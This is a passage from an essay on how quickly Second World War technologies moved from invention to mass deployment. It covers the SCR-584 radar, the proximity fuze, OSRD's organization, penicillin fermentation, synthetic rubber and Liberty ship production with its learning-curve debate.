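Building a batch of radar sets by hand brings forward first use and training much more than it brings forward mass deployment. The navy mounted a prototype of a naval version of the SCR-584 on the aircraft carrier *Lexington* in March 1943, about seven months before the factory-built version was working on two other carriers by October. The *Lexington*'s crew could find faults and work out how to use the equipment while the factory was still preparing. But a laboratory cannot build enough sets by hand to equip a fleet, and assembling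 them takes scientists away from designing the next radar.

The SCR-584 also required less operator training because it automated the tracking that operators of older sets had done by hand. Even so, Gross and Sampat contrast radar with medicines and the atomic bomb, which fitted fairly easily into existing practice. Radar required a new corps of trained operators and changes in strategy, no matter how many sets the factories could deliver.

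### The proximity fuze

Anti-aircraft shells usually missed, so gun crews set a timer before firing to make each shell explode near its target. If the timer is wrong by a tenth of a second, a shell travelling at 500 metres a second bursts 50 metres out of place. A proximity fuze replaces the timer with a small radio that transmits continuously and picks up the waves reflected from the aircraft. As the shell gets close, the reflected signal becomes strong enough to set off the explosive. The hard part was making a radio that could fit in the nose of a shell and survive being fired.

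British scientists had already done some research on such a fuze. The Americans began work in August 1940 under the physicist Merle Tuve, whose group was known as Section T. According to Carnegie Science's *Developing Proximity Fuze*, more than 40 companies and universities took part. The navy involved a manufacturer before the design was finished. According to NavWeaps, a naval history site, it sent a letter of intent to the Crosley Corporation, a radio maker, in November 1941 and ordered 500 fuzes in December. The first pilot fuzes flew in five-inch shells in January 1942 at the navy's test range in Dahlgren, Virginia.

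In August 1942 the cruiser *Cleveland* tested the fuze against radio-controlled target aircraft in Chesapeake Bay. Kolakowski writes in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History* that about 90 percent of the crew were new recruits. They shot down all three targets with four bursts on the first day of a three-day trial. Critics complained that the researchers had wasted two days of a warship's time. Crosley's production line produced its first accepted fuzes in September.

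The navy sent the first 5,000 shells to the Pacific with William Parsons, an officer who had worked on the fuze. According to Defense Media Network, he divided them among three ships, whose crews received training. On 5 January 1943 one of these ships, the cruiser *Helena*, shot down a Japanese dive bomber near Guadalcanal. The fuze had reached combat 29 months after American work on it began, while the SCR-584 took ten months longer. The fuze was at least as hard to design, but it fitted guns the navy already had and needed no operator of its own.

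Mass production came later. Citizendium's *Proximity fuze* puts the value of contracts at $60 million in 1942, $200 million in 1943, $300 million in 1944 and $450 million in 1945. About three-quarters of the total was for 1944 and 1945. By the end of the war, 112 companies had taken part in making 22 million fuzes. The price of a fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945.

Testing also became a large operation. Kolakowski reports that 1.8 million of the fuzes, about one in twelve, were for tests. Aircraft brought samples from each production lot to Dahlgren every day, some from 3,000 miles away, and the range worked around the clock. Even after two years in combat, the design still needed this testing, because otherwise a bad batch would go unnoticed until a ship came under attack.

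Gunners used the fuze and the SCR-584 together in the summer of 1944, when Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. Large numbers of both reached the English coast, along with the computers that aimed the guns. The guns shot down 17 percent of the flying bombs that entered their zone in the first week, and 74 percent in the last week of August. The number of shells needed for each hit fell from about 2,500 to about 100. More equipment arrived during those weeks, so practice does not explain all of the improvement, but the gunners clearly needed time to learn to use the equipment well.

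### The ban on land use

Secrecy was a major reason the navy got the fuze early. Unexploded shells would sink at sea, but on land the Germans might recover and study them. General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, advised against pursuing the fuze at all, according to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*. He and other air force generals feared that Germany would copy it or learn to jam it. They had reason to worry, because the Allies were sending far more bombers over Germany than Germany could send against them. Allen writes in a history of the fuze that the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed British and American strategy, banned its use anywhere an enemy might recover one.

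In June 1944 the American chiefs ordered the navy to share the fuze with ground forces. They and the British did not approve its use against land targets on the Continent until October, and Allied artillery first fired it at German troops that December, in the Battle of the Bulge. Shells that burst just above the ground were much deadlier to soldiers in the open or in trenches. The army had waited 23 months after the *Helena*'s success, nearly as long as the fuze had taken to develop.

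The ban accounted for only part of the 23 months. In 1943 production was still fairly small, the navy badly needed the fuzes, and artillery needed its own versions. But by the summer of 1944 output was large, and no factory or training program could have shortened the part of the wait caused by the ban.

Whether the ban was a mistake depends on how quickly Germany could have copied a captured fuze and fielded it, since capturing one would have gained Germany little if the war ended first. The Germans collected fragments during the Battle of the Bulge but had not pieced them together when the war ended about five months later. If they would have needed a year, the Allies could safely have lifted the ban in May 1944, before the Normandy landings, though nobody knew then when the war would end.

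The British took the opposite risk with the magnetron. They flew it over German-held territory from January 1943, and within days the Germans had recovered one from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam. German submarines did not get a workable receiver for detecting 10-centimetre radar until that autumn. By then Allied patrol aircraft had used it for about half a year, including the weeks when they helped defeat the submarines in the Atlantic. The risk was worth taking, since the British were bound to lose the secret. The chiefs may still have been right about the fuze, because a German fuze might have killed thousands of bomber crews, whereas a radar receiver mainly helped submarines to hide.

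### How OSRD organized the work

The Radiation Laboratory and Section T belonged to the system that became OSRD. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, proposed a National Defense Research Committee to President Roosevelt on 12 June 1940. Roosevelt created it 15 days later, a year and a half before the United States entered the war. The committee was supposed to show that a device was practical and then leave development to the military. This division did not work well, and in June 1941 Roosevelt put the committee inside the larger OSRD, which could also pay for development.

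Gross and Sampat find that much of OSRD's speed came from removing administrative delays. In the summer of 1940 its staff surveyed universities' researchers and equipment. They favoured contractors that could start with the fewest new people and buildings, even if this concentrated the money in a few places. MIT alone received 23 percent of OSRD's research spending. Officials could review a proposal within a week, and researchers usually began under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contracts were short, often six months, but both sides understood that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Each contract stated the goal in general terms and left the method to the scientists.

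Companies were harder to recruit. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any patents, and several firms refused to sign. After long negotiations, OSRD's lawyers agreed that a company could usually patent its own inventions, while the government kept a free licence for military use. The government kept the patents from laboratories it had largely paid for, such as the one at MIT.

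OSRD backed several rival methods for the atomic bomb, but with radar it mostly kept improving one, since the magnetron had already settled the most uncertain question. Officials rejected a proposal to divide the Radiation Laboratory among several universities because the parts of a radar system depend on each other and the teams needed to work together. An internal office found manufacturers for trial batches and helped them match the laboratory's results. OSRD committed about $100 million to radar work at MIT, a small sum compared with the more than $3 billion the armed services had spent on buying radar by 1945.

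There was some friction in the organization. The Naval Research Laboratory regarded Bush's scientists as competitors, and two OSRD divisions fought over radar-directed guns. Military liaison officers changed jobs so often that researchers kept losing the people who knew what the users wanted. For security, OSRD also let its divisions share only the information that the work required.

Gross and Sampat think the model is most useful in an acute crisis that raises many practical problems at once. In their main example, Covid-19, they argue that the American government concentrated on vaccines and might have done better with a single agency that also coordinated research on treatments, tests and hospital care. They suggest creating such an agency, or at least a set of emergency contracts, that the government could activate in a crisis. They say the model is less suited to climate change because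 private companies and households worldwide would have to adopt the new technology, and many already own equipment that still works. Research is also much more widespread than it was in 1940, so a central office today would have less to build from scratch and more people to coordinate.

OSRD's customer, the military, could also order people to use its results, which few civilian agencies could have done. Soldiers in the Pacific disliked atabrine, a malaria drug that could turn the skin yellow, and their generals were reluctant to make them take it. In 1943, OSRD's researchers established that the drug was safe and effective. General Douglas MacArthur essentially ordered his troops to take it, and by 1944 malaria had fallen sharply.

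## Scaling up a chemical or biological process: penicillin and synthetic rubber

Doctors wanted far more penicillin than anyone could make, whereas generals had to order soldiers to take atabrine. Penicillin came from a living mould, and a mould that thrives in a laboratory flask may do badly in a large tank. Ordinary chemical reactions can also be hard to scale up, since heat and impurities build up differently in a big vessel. American companies needed about two years from Pearl Harbor to make synthetic rubber in the quantities they had planned, even though they knew the chemistry and German factories had been producing it since before the war.

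### From mice to Peoria

On 25 May 1940 Howard Florey's team at Oxford injected eight mice with a lethal dose of bacteria and gave four of them penicillin. By the next morning only the treated mice were alive. But a person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse, and the team needed months to make enough penicillin for one patient. That patient, a policeman named Albert Alexander, received his first dose on 12 February 1941 (Conniff, 2020, *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*). The drug was so scarce that the researchers recovered it from his urine and injected it again.

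In July 1941 Florey and the biochemist Norman Heatley flew to New York to look for help. They were soon at the US Department of Agriculture's Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. The department's scientists had been developing ways to ferment moulds for years, as Shao points out in a paper on their part in the work.

When the British arrived, the mould yielded about four units of penicillin per millilitre of broth, according to UW–Madison. At a million units per patient, one course of treatment would have taken 250 litres of broth, before allowing for losses during purification. Those losses were substantial because each litre contained only about 2.4 milligrams of a drug that breaks down easily.

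### Growing the mould in tanks

The Peoria researchers first changed what they fed the mould. Corn steep liquor, a cheap by-product of making corn starch, raised the yield roughly tenfold. That would have cut the broth needed for one patient from 250 litres to about 25.

They also looked for better moulds, and found one on a rotten melon in a Peoria market. Researchers elsewhere exposed its descendants to X-rays and ultraviolet light and kept the mutants that made the most penicillin. At the University of Wisconsin, this work produced Q-176, a strain whose descendants manufacturers still use. A better strain raises output without new construction because the same tank yields more. Robert Burris, a biochemist on the Wisconsin project, recalled that one breakthrough doubled production in a month.

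The hardest change was growing the mould under the surface. Penicillium needs oxygen and naturally forms a thin film on top of a liquid, so the early producers grew it in many shallow bottles and pans, and had to double the surface to double their output. A 9,000-gallon tank holds as much as about 34,000 one-litre flasks, each of which somebody would have to sterilize, fill, seed and empty. But mould inside a deep tank suffocates unless a machine keeps stirring the broth and blowing air through it. The air must also be sterile, because some common bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and one leaking valve can ruin the whole batch. The strain from the melon grew much better submerged than the original strain, which did poorly, so producers had to improve the tanks and the strains together.

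Workers then had to extract the penicillin from the broth before it broke down. They chilled and acidified the broth, drew the penicillin into a solvent and moved it back into water, a method Heatley had worked out at Oxford. Higher yields also made extraction easier, because the plant had less liquid to process for each dose.

On 1 March 1944 Pfizer opened the first commercial plant for growing the mould submerged on a large scale, according to Sundin (2024), in *Today in World War II History*. Pfizer had installed 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each in a former ice factory in Brooklyn. The plant opened 45 months after the mouse experiment and 32 months after Florey's flight to New York.

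### Output and rationing

In the spring of 1943 the US Army decided to buy 150 million units of penicillin a week for its hospitals, according to HistoryNet, or about 650 million a month. American companies could not yet make that much. Time's *Science* reported in mid-1944 that they had produced 100 billion units that May, 250 times as much as a year earlier, which puts output in May 1943 at about 400 million units.

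HistoryNet gives annual US penicillin output as 21 billion units in 1943, 1,633 billion in 1944 and 7,052 billion in 1945. At a million units per patient, that was enough for about 21,000 patients in 1943, 1.6 million in 1944 and 7 million in 1945. Bangladesh Post's *Penicillin WWII and commercial production* gives slightly different figures of 1,663 billion for 1944 and more than 6,800 billion for 1945.

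By 1944 the army was taking 85 percent of the penicillin produced. A committee led by Chester Keefer, a Boston physician, decided which civilians could have the drug. It favoured patients whom other drugs could not cure and from whose treatment doctors could learn. In the spring of 1944 officials doubled the civilian supply and sent penicillin to another 1,000 hospitals. On 15 March 1945 the government let ordinary pharmacies sell it, four years and a month after Alexander's first dose.

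Penicillin reached mass deployment on two different dates because officials rationed it. Companies made 2.3 million doses for the Normandy landings, so by June 1944 the drug was widely available to the wounded troops for whom the government had hurried it, while civilians waited another nine months. If officials had distributed the 1944 supply without regard to need, the wounded would have waited longer too.

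### The attempt to make penicillin without the mould

While biologists were improving the mould, hundreds of American and British chemists were trying to make penicillin from simpler chemicals. The US War Production Board, which directed industry during the war, spent heavily on both this work and fermentation. The chemists had good reason to think they could succeed, because companies were already making enormous quantities of sulfa drugs, the main treatment for infected wounds before penicillin, by chemical synthesis alone. Making penicillin this way would have removed the need for sterile air and an unpredictable mould.

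In mid-1944 Florey was still reporting progress, but the chemists never synthesized a useful amount of penicillin. They did not settle its structure until 1945, and the first practical synthesis came in 1957.

Trying to synthesize penicillin was still sensible in 1942, because synthesis and fermentation could fail for unrelated reasons, unlike the six Covid-19 vaccines that all depended on the spike protein. If fermentation had a 60 percent chance of working in time and synthesis a 20 percent chance, trying both would have given a 68 percent chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.8). The extra eight percentage points were worth some chemists' time, given how many soldiers were dying of infections. By the time Pfizer's tanks were running, the case for synthesis was weak, because once fermentation looked 95 percent certain, synthesis added only one point.

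The bet on synthetic penicillin may also have slowed production by fermentation. A company that expected the chemists to succeed had reason not to build a fermentation plant, because a cheap synthetic drug would have made it worthless. Government money for plants made that risk easier to accept.

### Rubber without plantations

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled almost all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. The United States lost 97 percent of its supply of natural rubber, according to Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*. About 70 percent of rubber went into tyres, for which there was no good substitute. The national stockpile peaked that April at 634,000 long tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate. (A long ton is 2,240 pounds, slightly more than a tonne.)

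The best replacement for natural rubber was a German invention called Buna S, which Americans renamed GR-S. It consists of long chains of butadiene and styrene, in a ratio of about three to one. According to *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), the Germans had made considerable progress in using it for tyres by 1938. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights through a patent-sharing deal with the German chemical company I.G. Farben. American companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so almost nobody in the country had experience making it.

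The government quickly cleared two obstacles. On 19 December 1941, less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor, the American owners of synthetic rubber patents pooled them in a government company, *Time* reported. In March 1942 officials and industry agreed on a common formula. Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and U.S. Rubber then designed, built and ran government-owned plants, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*. The companies used a standard unit of 30,000 tons a year, so engineers did not have to design each plant from scratch.

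Solo thinks the patent deal did harm later. Companies received the same fees whether or not they improved the process, so they had little reason to try. But he grants that it let them start work with very little negotiation, which mattered more in 1942.

### The year before Pearl Harbor

Most of the avoidable delay came before any of this. According to *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field 2025), an earlier draft of the same paper, officials warned President Roosevelt in September 1940 that rubber plants would take 18 months to build. Had work begun then, the first plants would have been ready in about March 1942, just as imports were ending.

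But the money had to come from Jesse Jones, a Texas banker who controlled the government's main lending agency. He doubted that Japan would cut off the natural rubber supply and did not want to waste public funds on expensive plants. In February 1941 he cancelled the synthetic rubber program, then agreed in May to a much smaller one. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a butadiene plant.

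Officials then kept raising the target, from 400,000 tons a year in January 1942 to 845,000 in September.

### Alcohol or petroleum

Butadiene can be made from alcohol or petroleum. Standard Oil's plan used only petroleum, which was cheaper in the long run and would give refineries a market for their by-products. Senators from farm states wanted to use alcohol made from surplus grain. Russian factories had already made butadiene from alcohol, and American whiskey distilleries could switch to industrial alcohol quickly. In May 1942 the War Production Board agreed to 220,000 tons of butadiene a year from alcohol.

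Congress went further in July and passed a bill requiring rubber from farm products. Roosevelt vetoed it and appointed the Rubber Survey Committee under the financier Bernard Baruch. The committee asked for a few more plants and guaranteed priority for equipment, but it kept the existing designs because it thought changing them would lose time.

Field's draft lists when each large plant started and how much it had made by June 1944. The last column below compares that output with what the plant would have made had it run at rated capacity from its first month.

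| Raw material | First month | Rated capacity, long tons of butadiene a year | Output to June 1944 as a share of rated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | February 1943 | 80,000 | 133% |
| Alcohol | July 1943 | 80,000 | 119% |
| Alcohol | August 1943 | 60,000 | 136% |
| Petroleum | April 1943 | 30,000 | 59% |
| Petroleum | May 1943 | 15,000 | 118% |
| Petroleum | February 1944 | 100,000 | 44% |
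| Petroleum | April 1944 | 50,000 | 29% |
| Petroleum | August 1944 | 55,000 | none |

The petroleum plants were more complicated and used processes that nobody had run at full scale. They also competed with the aviation fuel program for butylene, a refinery gas, and for valves, pumps and engineers. Some companies tried to save time by fitting second-hand equipment and leaving out spare pumps, but their plants then had to shut down to replace broken parts and install the missing pumps. In 1943 the alcohol plants produced 82 percent of the country's butadiene. Time's *Rubber toward a triumph* predicted that the oil industry would supply most of the raw material by the end of that year, but alcohol still accounted for 65 percent of butadiene in 1944.

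Butyl, a newer rubber that Standard Oil had developed, did much worse. The Rubber Survey Committee wanted 60,000 tons of it in 1943, but the company made 1,373. Its first unit, at Baton Rouge, Louisiana, had such serious problems that the company had to start a new research program, which did not produce a satisfactory design until June 1944.

Solo calculates that another 163,000 tons of alcohol capacity could have replaced all 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity. The calculation relies partly on hindsight, because in 1942 nobody knew that the alcohol plants would eventually produce nearly twice their rated capacity. But critics had argued at the time that the alcohol process was simpler and already proven in foreign factories, and they were right about speed. Field doubts that the Normandy landings could have gone ahead in June 1944 without rubber made from alcohol. Petroleum became the preferred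 raw material after the war, when cost mattered more than time.

### Too much synthetic rubber and too little natural

ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) puts GR-S output at about 3,300 long tons by mid-1942. In 1943 the plants made 181,470 tons, less than half of the 400,000 that officials had promised. Butadiene production in 1944 was enough for roughly 700,000 tons of GR-S, and ICIS puts 1945 output at 756,000 tons.

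By then the tyre factories were causing the delay. Mixtures of synthetic and natural rubber took longer to mill and needed up to a third more labour. From January to August 1944 a shortage of milling capacity limited how much rubber of any kind the factories could use. Manufacturers could use more synthetic rubber in large truck tyres if they reinforced them with rayon cord, but that was also scarce. Stocks of unused synthetic rubber more than doubled in the first half of 1944, from about 44,000 tons to 104,000.

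The country was meanwhile running out of natural rubber, and the stockpile had fallen to 94,000 tons by the end of 1944. Experts had told the Rubber Survey Committee that natural rubber would make up no more than 10 percent of the total needed, but at the end of the war it made up about 30 percent, and aircraft tyres still had to be made entirely from it. Although the country had plenty of oil, the government had rationed petrol and imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour to save tyres.

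Historians disagree about how well the program did. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, treats it as a success in which plants started up quickly once officials had settled the main disputes. Solo calls it a failure by its own targets, since the 1943 output of all synthetic rubbers was just over a third of what the committee had ordered. He argues that the program escaped disaster only because the Allies put off invading France until 1944. Both views are reasonable, because the companies built a large industry very fast but still too late for the year planners had expected to need it most.

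### Why known chemistry still took years

Knowing the reaction saved the American companies years of research, but they still had to design, equip, build and start up the plants. Even the quickest large project took about 18 months. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, the government authorized a butadiene plant at Institute, West Virginia, in August 1941 and raised its planned capacity from 10,000 to 80,000 tons late that year. It began production in early 1943. Officials' 1940 estimate of 18 months was therefore a good one for a fairly simple process, and even wartime priority did not shorten the time much. The largest petroleum plant started a year later and ran at less than half its rated capacity for its first five months.

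The quantities explain much of the difference from penicillin. All the penicillin that American companies made in 1945 would have weighed only about four tonnes if pure. Pfizer could make a sizeable share of the early supply in one converted building, and a better strain could double the output of existing tanks. Better chemistry could not raise rubber output in the same way, because every ton of rubber requires about a ton of raw material. The rubber program needed 51 plants, which cost about $700 million.

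Stockpiling natural rubber before the war could have saved much more time. Field estimates that the government could have bought enough to replace all the wartime synthetic rubber for about $600 million, plus $180 million for storage. Building and running the synthetic plants cost about $2.2 billion. His plan would have required importing an extra 1.34 million tons, about 16 months of imports at the 1941 rate, when ships were already scarce. Jones argued that buying faster would have pushed up the price. Field replies that the plantations had plenty of spare capacity, which seems a good answer on price but doesn't solve the shipping problem.

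A smaller purchase would still have helped, and some ways of getting more rubber were cheap. In the summer of 1941 the navy wanted ships from Asia to unload their rubber at San Francisco and go straight back for more, instead of sailing on through the Panama Canal to New York. Jones would not pay the extra cost of sending the rubber east by rail.

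## Designing for speed and learning on the job: the Liberty ships

Ships were too scarce in 1941 to carry much extra rubber, partly because Germany had been sinking them since the war began. According to *Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf, 1990), submarines, mines, aircraft and warships destroyed more than 215 merchant ships in the last four months of 1939. British yards were soon full. In September 1940 the British government organized a mission to North America to order 60 cargo ships of about 10,000 deadweight tons each (the weight a ship can carry). The mission found too few building berths there as well, so the order would require building new shipyards first.

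The United States then adapted the British plans for its own emergency fleet. American yards built about 2,700 of these Liberty ships, far more than anyone had previously built of one large seagoing design. The design saved time partly because ordinary factories could make the parts and inexperienced workers could assemble them. The yards also became much faster over time, and economists have argued ever since about how much of the improvement came from practice.

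### An old engine on purpose

The British plans were for a tramp steamer, a plain freighter with a 2,500-horsepower engine and a speed of 11 knots. It had a triple-expansion engine, in which steam drives three pistons in turn as its pressure falls. Marine Link dates the engine design to the 1870s. By 1940 turbines and diesels had largely replaced it, but a turbine spins much faster than a propeller should, so it needs precisely cut gears. The few factories that could make those gears were busy with warships, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. Large diesels were also hard to get.

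Existing engineering works could build the old engine quickly. It burned a lot of fuel, but *Maritime Reporter* (2002) notes that fairly inexperienced crews could run it. Choosing this engine therefore shortened training as well as production.

The design's main drawback was its low speed. Crossing 3,000 nautical miles takes 11.4 days at 11 knots and 7.8 days at 16 knots. If each crossing also requires ten days in port, the faster ship can carry about 20 percent more cargo in a year. But the first Victory ship, the Liberty's turbine-driven successor, was not completed until February 1944, according to *Liberty Ship or Victory Ship?*, a hobby site. The faster ship would need ten years to match the total cargo carried by a slower one delivered two years earlier. This calculation leaves out the faster ship's better chance of escaping submarines, which mattered a great deal in 1942. Even so,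 Watson-Watt's rule of taking the third-best design held for freighters as well as for radar.

### Moving work off the berth

A yard builds each hull on a sloping berth at the water's edge and can't start another there until it launches the first. A yard with N berths, where each ship occupies a berth for T days, can launch 30N/T ships a month. Oregon Shipbuilding, in Portland, had 11 berths and cut T to 17 days in mid-1943, which works out to 19 ships a month. Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, reports that average time on the berth fell by 80 percent between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth. That increased launch capacity as much as having five times as many berths would have.

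Shipbuilders had traditionally riveted a hull together on the berth, one piece of steel at a time. In the Liberty yards, workers in large inland shops welded plates into sections weighing up to 45 tons, and cranes lifted the sections onto the hull. About 80 percent of a ship's steel was in sections before the builders laid the keel, the bottom plates that come first. This let more people work on a ship at once, and in better conditions. They could also turn the plates to suit automatic welding machines (Thompson 1997, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*).

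Welding was also easier to teach than riveting, and the yards trained people who had never built a ship to do a few tasks repeatedly. Each ship had nearly 600,000 feet of welded joints, which took about a third of the direct labour. Henry Kaiser, the contractor behind several West Coast yards, told *Time* after one record that he hadn't known beforehand whether prefabrication would work.

If a finished ship had a small mistake, such as a wrong door, managers also often sent it to a repair yard so that the next ship could start in its berth on time.

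### From 244 days to 42

The first Liberty ship of all, built in Baltimore in 1941, took 244 days from keel to delivery. Later averages were much lower:

| Ships | Days from keel to delivery |
|---|---|
| First Liberty ship, 1941 | 244 |
| Average, May 1942 | 151 |
| Average, June 1942 | 118 |
| Average, last third of 1943 | 41–42 |

For comparison, *Time* reported that West Coast yards in the First World War had averaged 309 days on somewhat smaller ships.

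These figures exaggerate the improvement because they start from the laying of the keel, and prefabrication moved work to before that date. Naval Gazing puts the full time for a typical 1943 ship at about 85 days, including 35 spent making sections before the keel was laid. Adding those 35 days to the late-1943 average gives about 77 days. The builders of the first ships did much more of the work on the berth, so the true reduction was probably closer to two-thirds than to five-sixths.

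The most famous figure is also misleading. The Richmond No. 2 yard in California launched the *Robert E. Peary* 4 days and 15 hours after laying its keel, and delivered it three days later. Workers had prefabricated much more of the ship than usual, and managers diverted people and equipment to it from the yard's other ships. Thompson calls the *Peary* a publicity stunt. The yard's next fastest ship took 25 days. At the *Peary*'s pace, the yard's 12 berths would have launched 2.6 ships a day, while all the country's Liberty yards together delivered 3.4 a day in 1943.

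### Building the yards first

The government announced a program of 200 ships on 3 January 1941. A week later, builders broke ground in Los Angeles for the California Shipbuilding Corporation's yard, known as Calship. Its workers laid their first keel 134 days later, on 24 May, and delivered the ship on 27 February 1942, more than 13 months after groundbreaking. Howard Vickery, the admiral who ran the construction program, told Congress that it took about a year to put in a yard and "get really producing".

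Shipbuilding overlapped with part of that year. At South Portland, Maine, workers laid a keel in September 1941. The following January, only three of the yard's seven planned cranes were working, and it had four ships under construction, two of which workers were welding largely by hand. Starting early gave the yard its first ships sooner, but each took far more labour.

Meanwhile the target kept rising, and by the middle of 1942 it stood at 26.9 million deadweight tons for 1942 and 1943 together, nearly 50 percent more than Roosevelt had asked for in January. By June 1943 the country had 81 yards in almost full operation, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1943* (1943). The shipbuilders met their goals for those two years, unlike most other war industries.

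New ships exceeded losses every month from December 1942, Naval Gazing reports. That is a reasonable date for mass deployment because the program's purpose was to keep enough ships afloat, although better defences against submarines also helped achieve this. The date was 23 months after the program was announced, and the first ship had taken about half that time.

### The learning curve

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, described in 1936 how the cost of an aircraft fell as a plant built more of them. The usual formula is

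y = a x^(−b),

where a is the labour needed for the first unit, y is the labour needed for unit number x, and b sets how fast the labour falls. Each time total output doubles, the labour per unit is multiplied by 2^(−b). If a doubling saves 20 percent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, which gives b = 0.32. Ship 100 will then take 100^(−0.32), or about 23 percent, of the labour of ship 1. Most of the saving comes early. Ship 10 already takes only 48 percent.

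In 1945 Allen Searle found that each time a yard doubled the number of ships it had built, labour per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent, depending on the yard. At Calship the first Liberty ship took 1,735,000 labour hours and the last of 336 took 475,000, a fall of 14 percent per doubling. A planner who had assumed 20 percent would have expected the last ship to take about 267,000 hours. Labour per ship also sometimes rose. Oregon's best ship took 294,000 hours but its last took 530,000, which a fixed percentage reduction per doubling can't explain.

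Leonard Rapping's 1965 study made the Liberty ships a textbook case of learning on the job. After accounting for the labour and the number of berths each yard used, he found that doubling a yard's past output raised its current output by 11 to 34 percent. Robert Lucas, a leading theorist of economic growth, called the Liberty data "the best evidence I know of" on productivity gains at work. Every yard was building nearly the same ship, so little except experience seemed to have changed.

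A government in a hurry needs to know why the yards got faster as well as by how much. If practice made them faster, placing large orders early would speed up later production, but if better equipment did, the government should have bought it at the start.

### What changed at Calship besides experience

Thompson found records in the National Archives showing that yards kept buying cranes, welding machines and workshops without adding berths. Rapping had used the number of berths as a measure of all of a yard's equipment, so he attributed the effects of these purchases to experience.

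Calship's original 14 berths and their supporting plant accounted for only about a third of what the government eventually approved for the yard. In January 1942, after workers had laid 19 keels, the government approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication and automatic welding. In June, after the 50th keel, it approved another $1.9 million, mostly for bigger cranes. Spending on equipment rose almost in step with the number of ships built, so it is easy to confuse their effects in a statistical study.

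Comparisons between yards give this some support. Four yards with above-average productivity averaged 41 tons of crane capacity per berth, against 27 tons at three less productive yards. But one of the less productive yards, Bethlehem-Fairfield in Baltimore, had spent more per berth on machinery than any of the others, so equipment can't fully explain the differences in productivity.

Some of the new equipment probably reflected what managers had learned from the early ships, both at their own yards and at others. Vickery told Congress that extra spending often came from people thinking of something new they wanted, and he went from yard to yard telling managers what others were doing better. Thompson counters that the big purchases followed sudden new orders, such as the contract for 109 more ships that Calship won in January 1942, but the timing of the orders doesn't explain what equipment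 the yards chose.

Thompson's 1997 working paper attributes most of the fall in labour at Calship to completing the yard and adding equipment. It leaves at most 10 percent of the fall unexplained and concludes that there is "no room for learning by doing".

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Thompson attributes the whole 45 percent fall in labour per ship over the first 20 ships to the completion of the yard. But a learning curve in which labour falls 13 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, a rate within Searle's range, would produce the same fall. The unfinished yard certainly slowed the early ships. Labour per ship fluctuated until January 1942, then began to fall steadily. But new workers also had the most to learn on these ships, and the records do not separate the two effects.

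Second, the calculation for the later ships has no term for experience. Thompson also estimates equipment partly from the number of ships already built, to correct for errors in the equipment figures. This correction is valid only if past production reduces labour through equipment alone, which is the point in dispute.

The published article, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), makes a weaker claim in its summary. It reports that estimates of learning are sensitive to including the equipment data, and that yards achieved part of the measured gain at the expense of quality. This claim is much easier to accept because it implies that Rapping's estimates were too high, but not that the true figure was zero.

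### Hull fractures

The loss of quality was visible in the hulls. On 16 January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new welded tanker, broke in two in calm water at her dock in Portland. Liberty hulls were cracking too. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered a fracture that sank or endangered the ship, and another 291 had less serious ones. Together these ships made up about 15 percent of the Liberty fleet.

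Officials had knowingly accepted some of this risk. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated inspections, told yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than making them fully durable. Some welders, who earned bonuses for fast work, filled joints with loose pieces of metal and welded over them. At Calship some unskilled welders sent friends to take their qualifying tests.

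Thompson finds that the ships Calship built fastest were the most likely to crack. Among ships begun before May 1943, the predicted chance of a fracture rose from almost nothing to nearly a third as direct labour fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000. Design changes then cut that chance to about a tenth for ships built with the same labour. Much of the danger therefore came from the design, and the yards could fix it without slowing down. Investigators identified the changes only after ships had begun to break, and they needed more than thirty research projects to understand the problem.

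Faster construction still saved far more shipping time than fractures lost. Thompson assumes that a serious fracture took a ship out of service for two months and a lesser one for a month. At those rates, the fractures in 63 of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships meant an average loss of about eight days per ship built, while construction time had fallen by more than 200 days. Thompson estimates that losses from fractures never exceeded the equivalent of 3 percent of the labour needed for the first ship. These estimates do not account for sailors' lives, and two Liberty ships sank after their hulls failed in heavy weather.

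### Evidence from other war industries

The Liberty ships were one design built at a few yards, so they can't show how much practice matters in general. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in American war plants, along with cost figures for more than 500 military products. In most industries, experience and time increase together, so one can't tell whether costs fell because a firm had made more or because technology had improved everywhere. War production rose quickly and then dropped, which helps separate the two effects. For example, Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had collapsed by the following spring, but labour per car kept falling.

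Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway. If a product's cost halved, experience alone would have cut it by about 29 percent. The split is an average, and experience lowered costs much more for some products than for others. It also does not test Thompson's explanation, because "experience" here includes anything that grew along with a product's output, such as research or better machines.

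Large orders may also make plants more productive by forcing managers to act. Older studies had trouble showing this because officials favoured plants that were already improving. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) uses shifts in military strategy to get round this problem. When the generals wanted more bombers, for instance, every bomber plant got more orders, efficient or not. In the average aircraft plant, each extra 1 percent of demand raised productivity by about a third of 1 percent, after allowing for longer hours and extra shifts.

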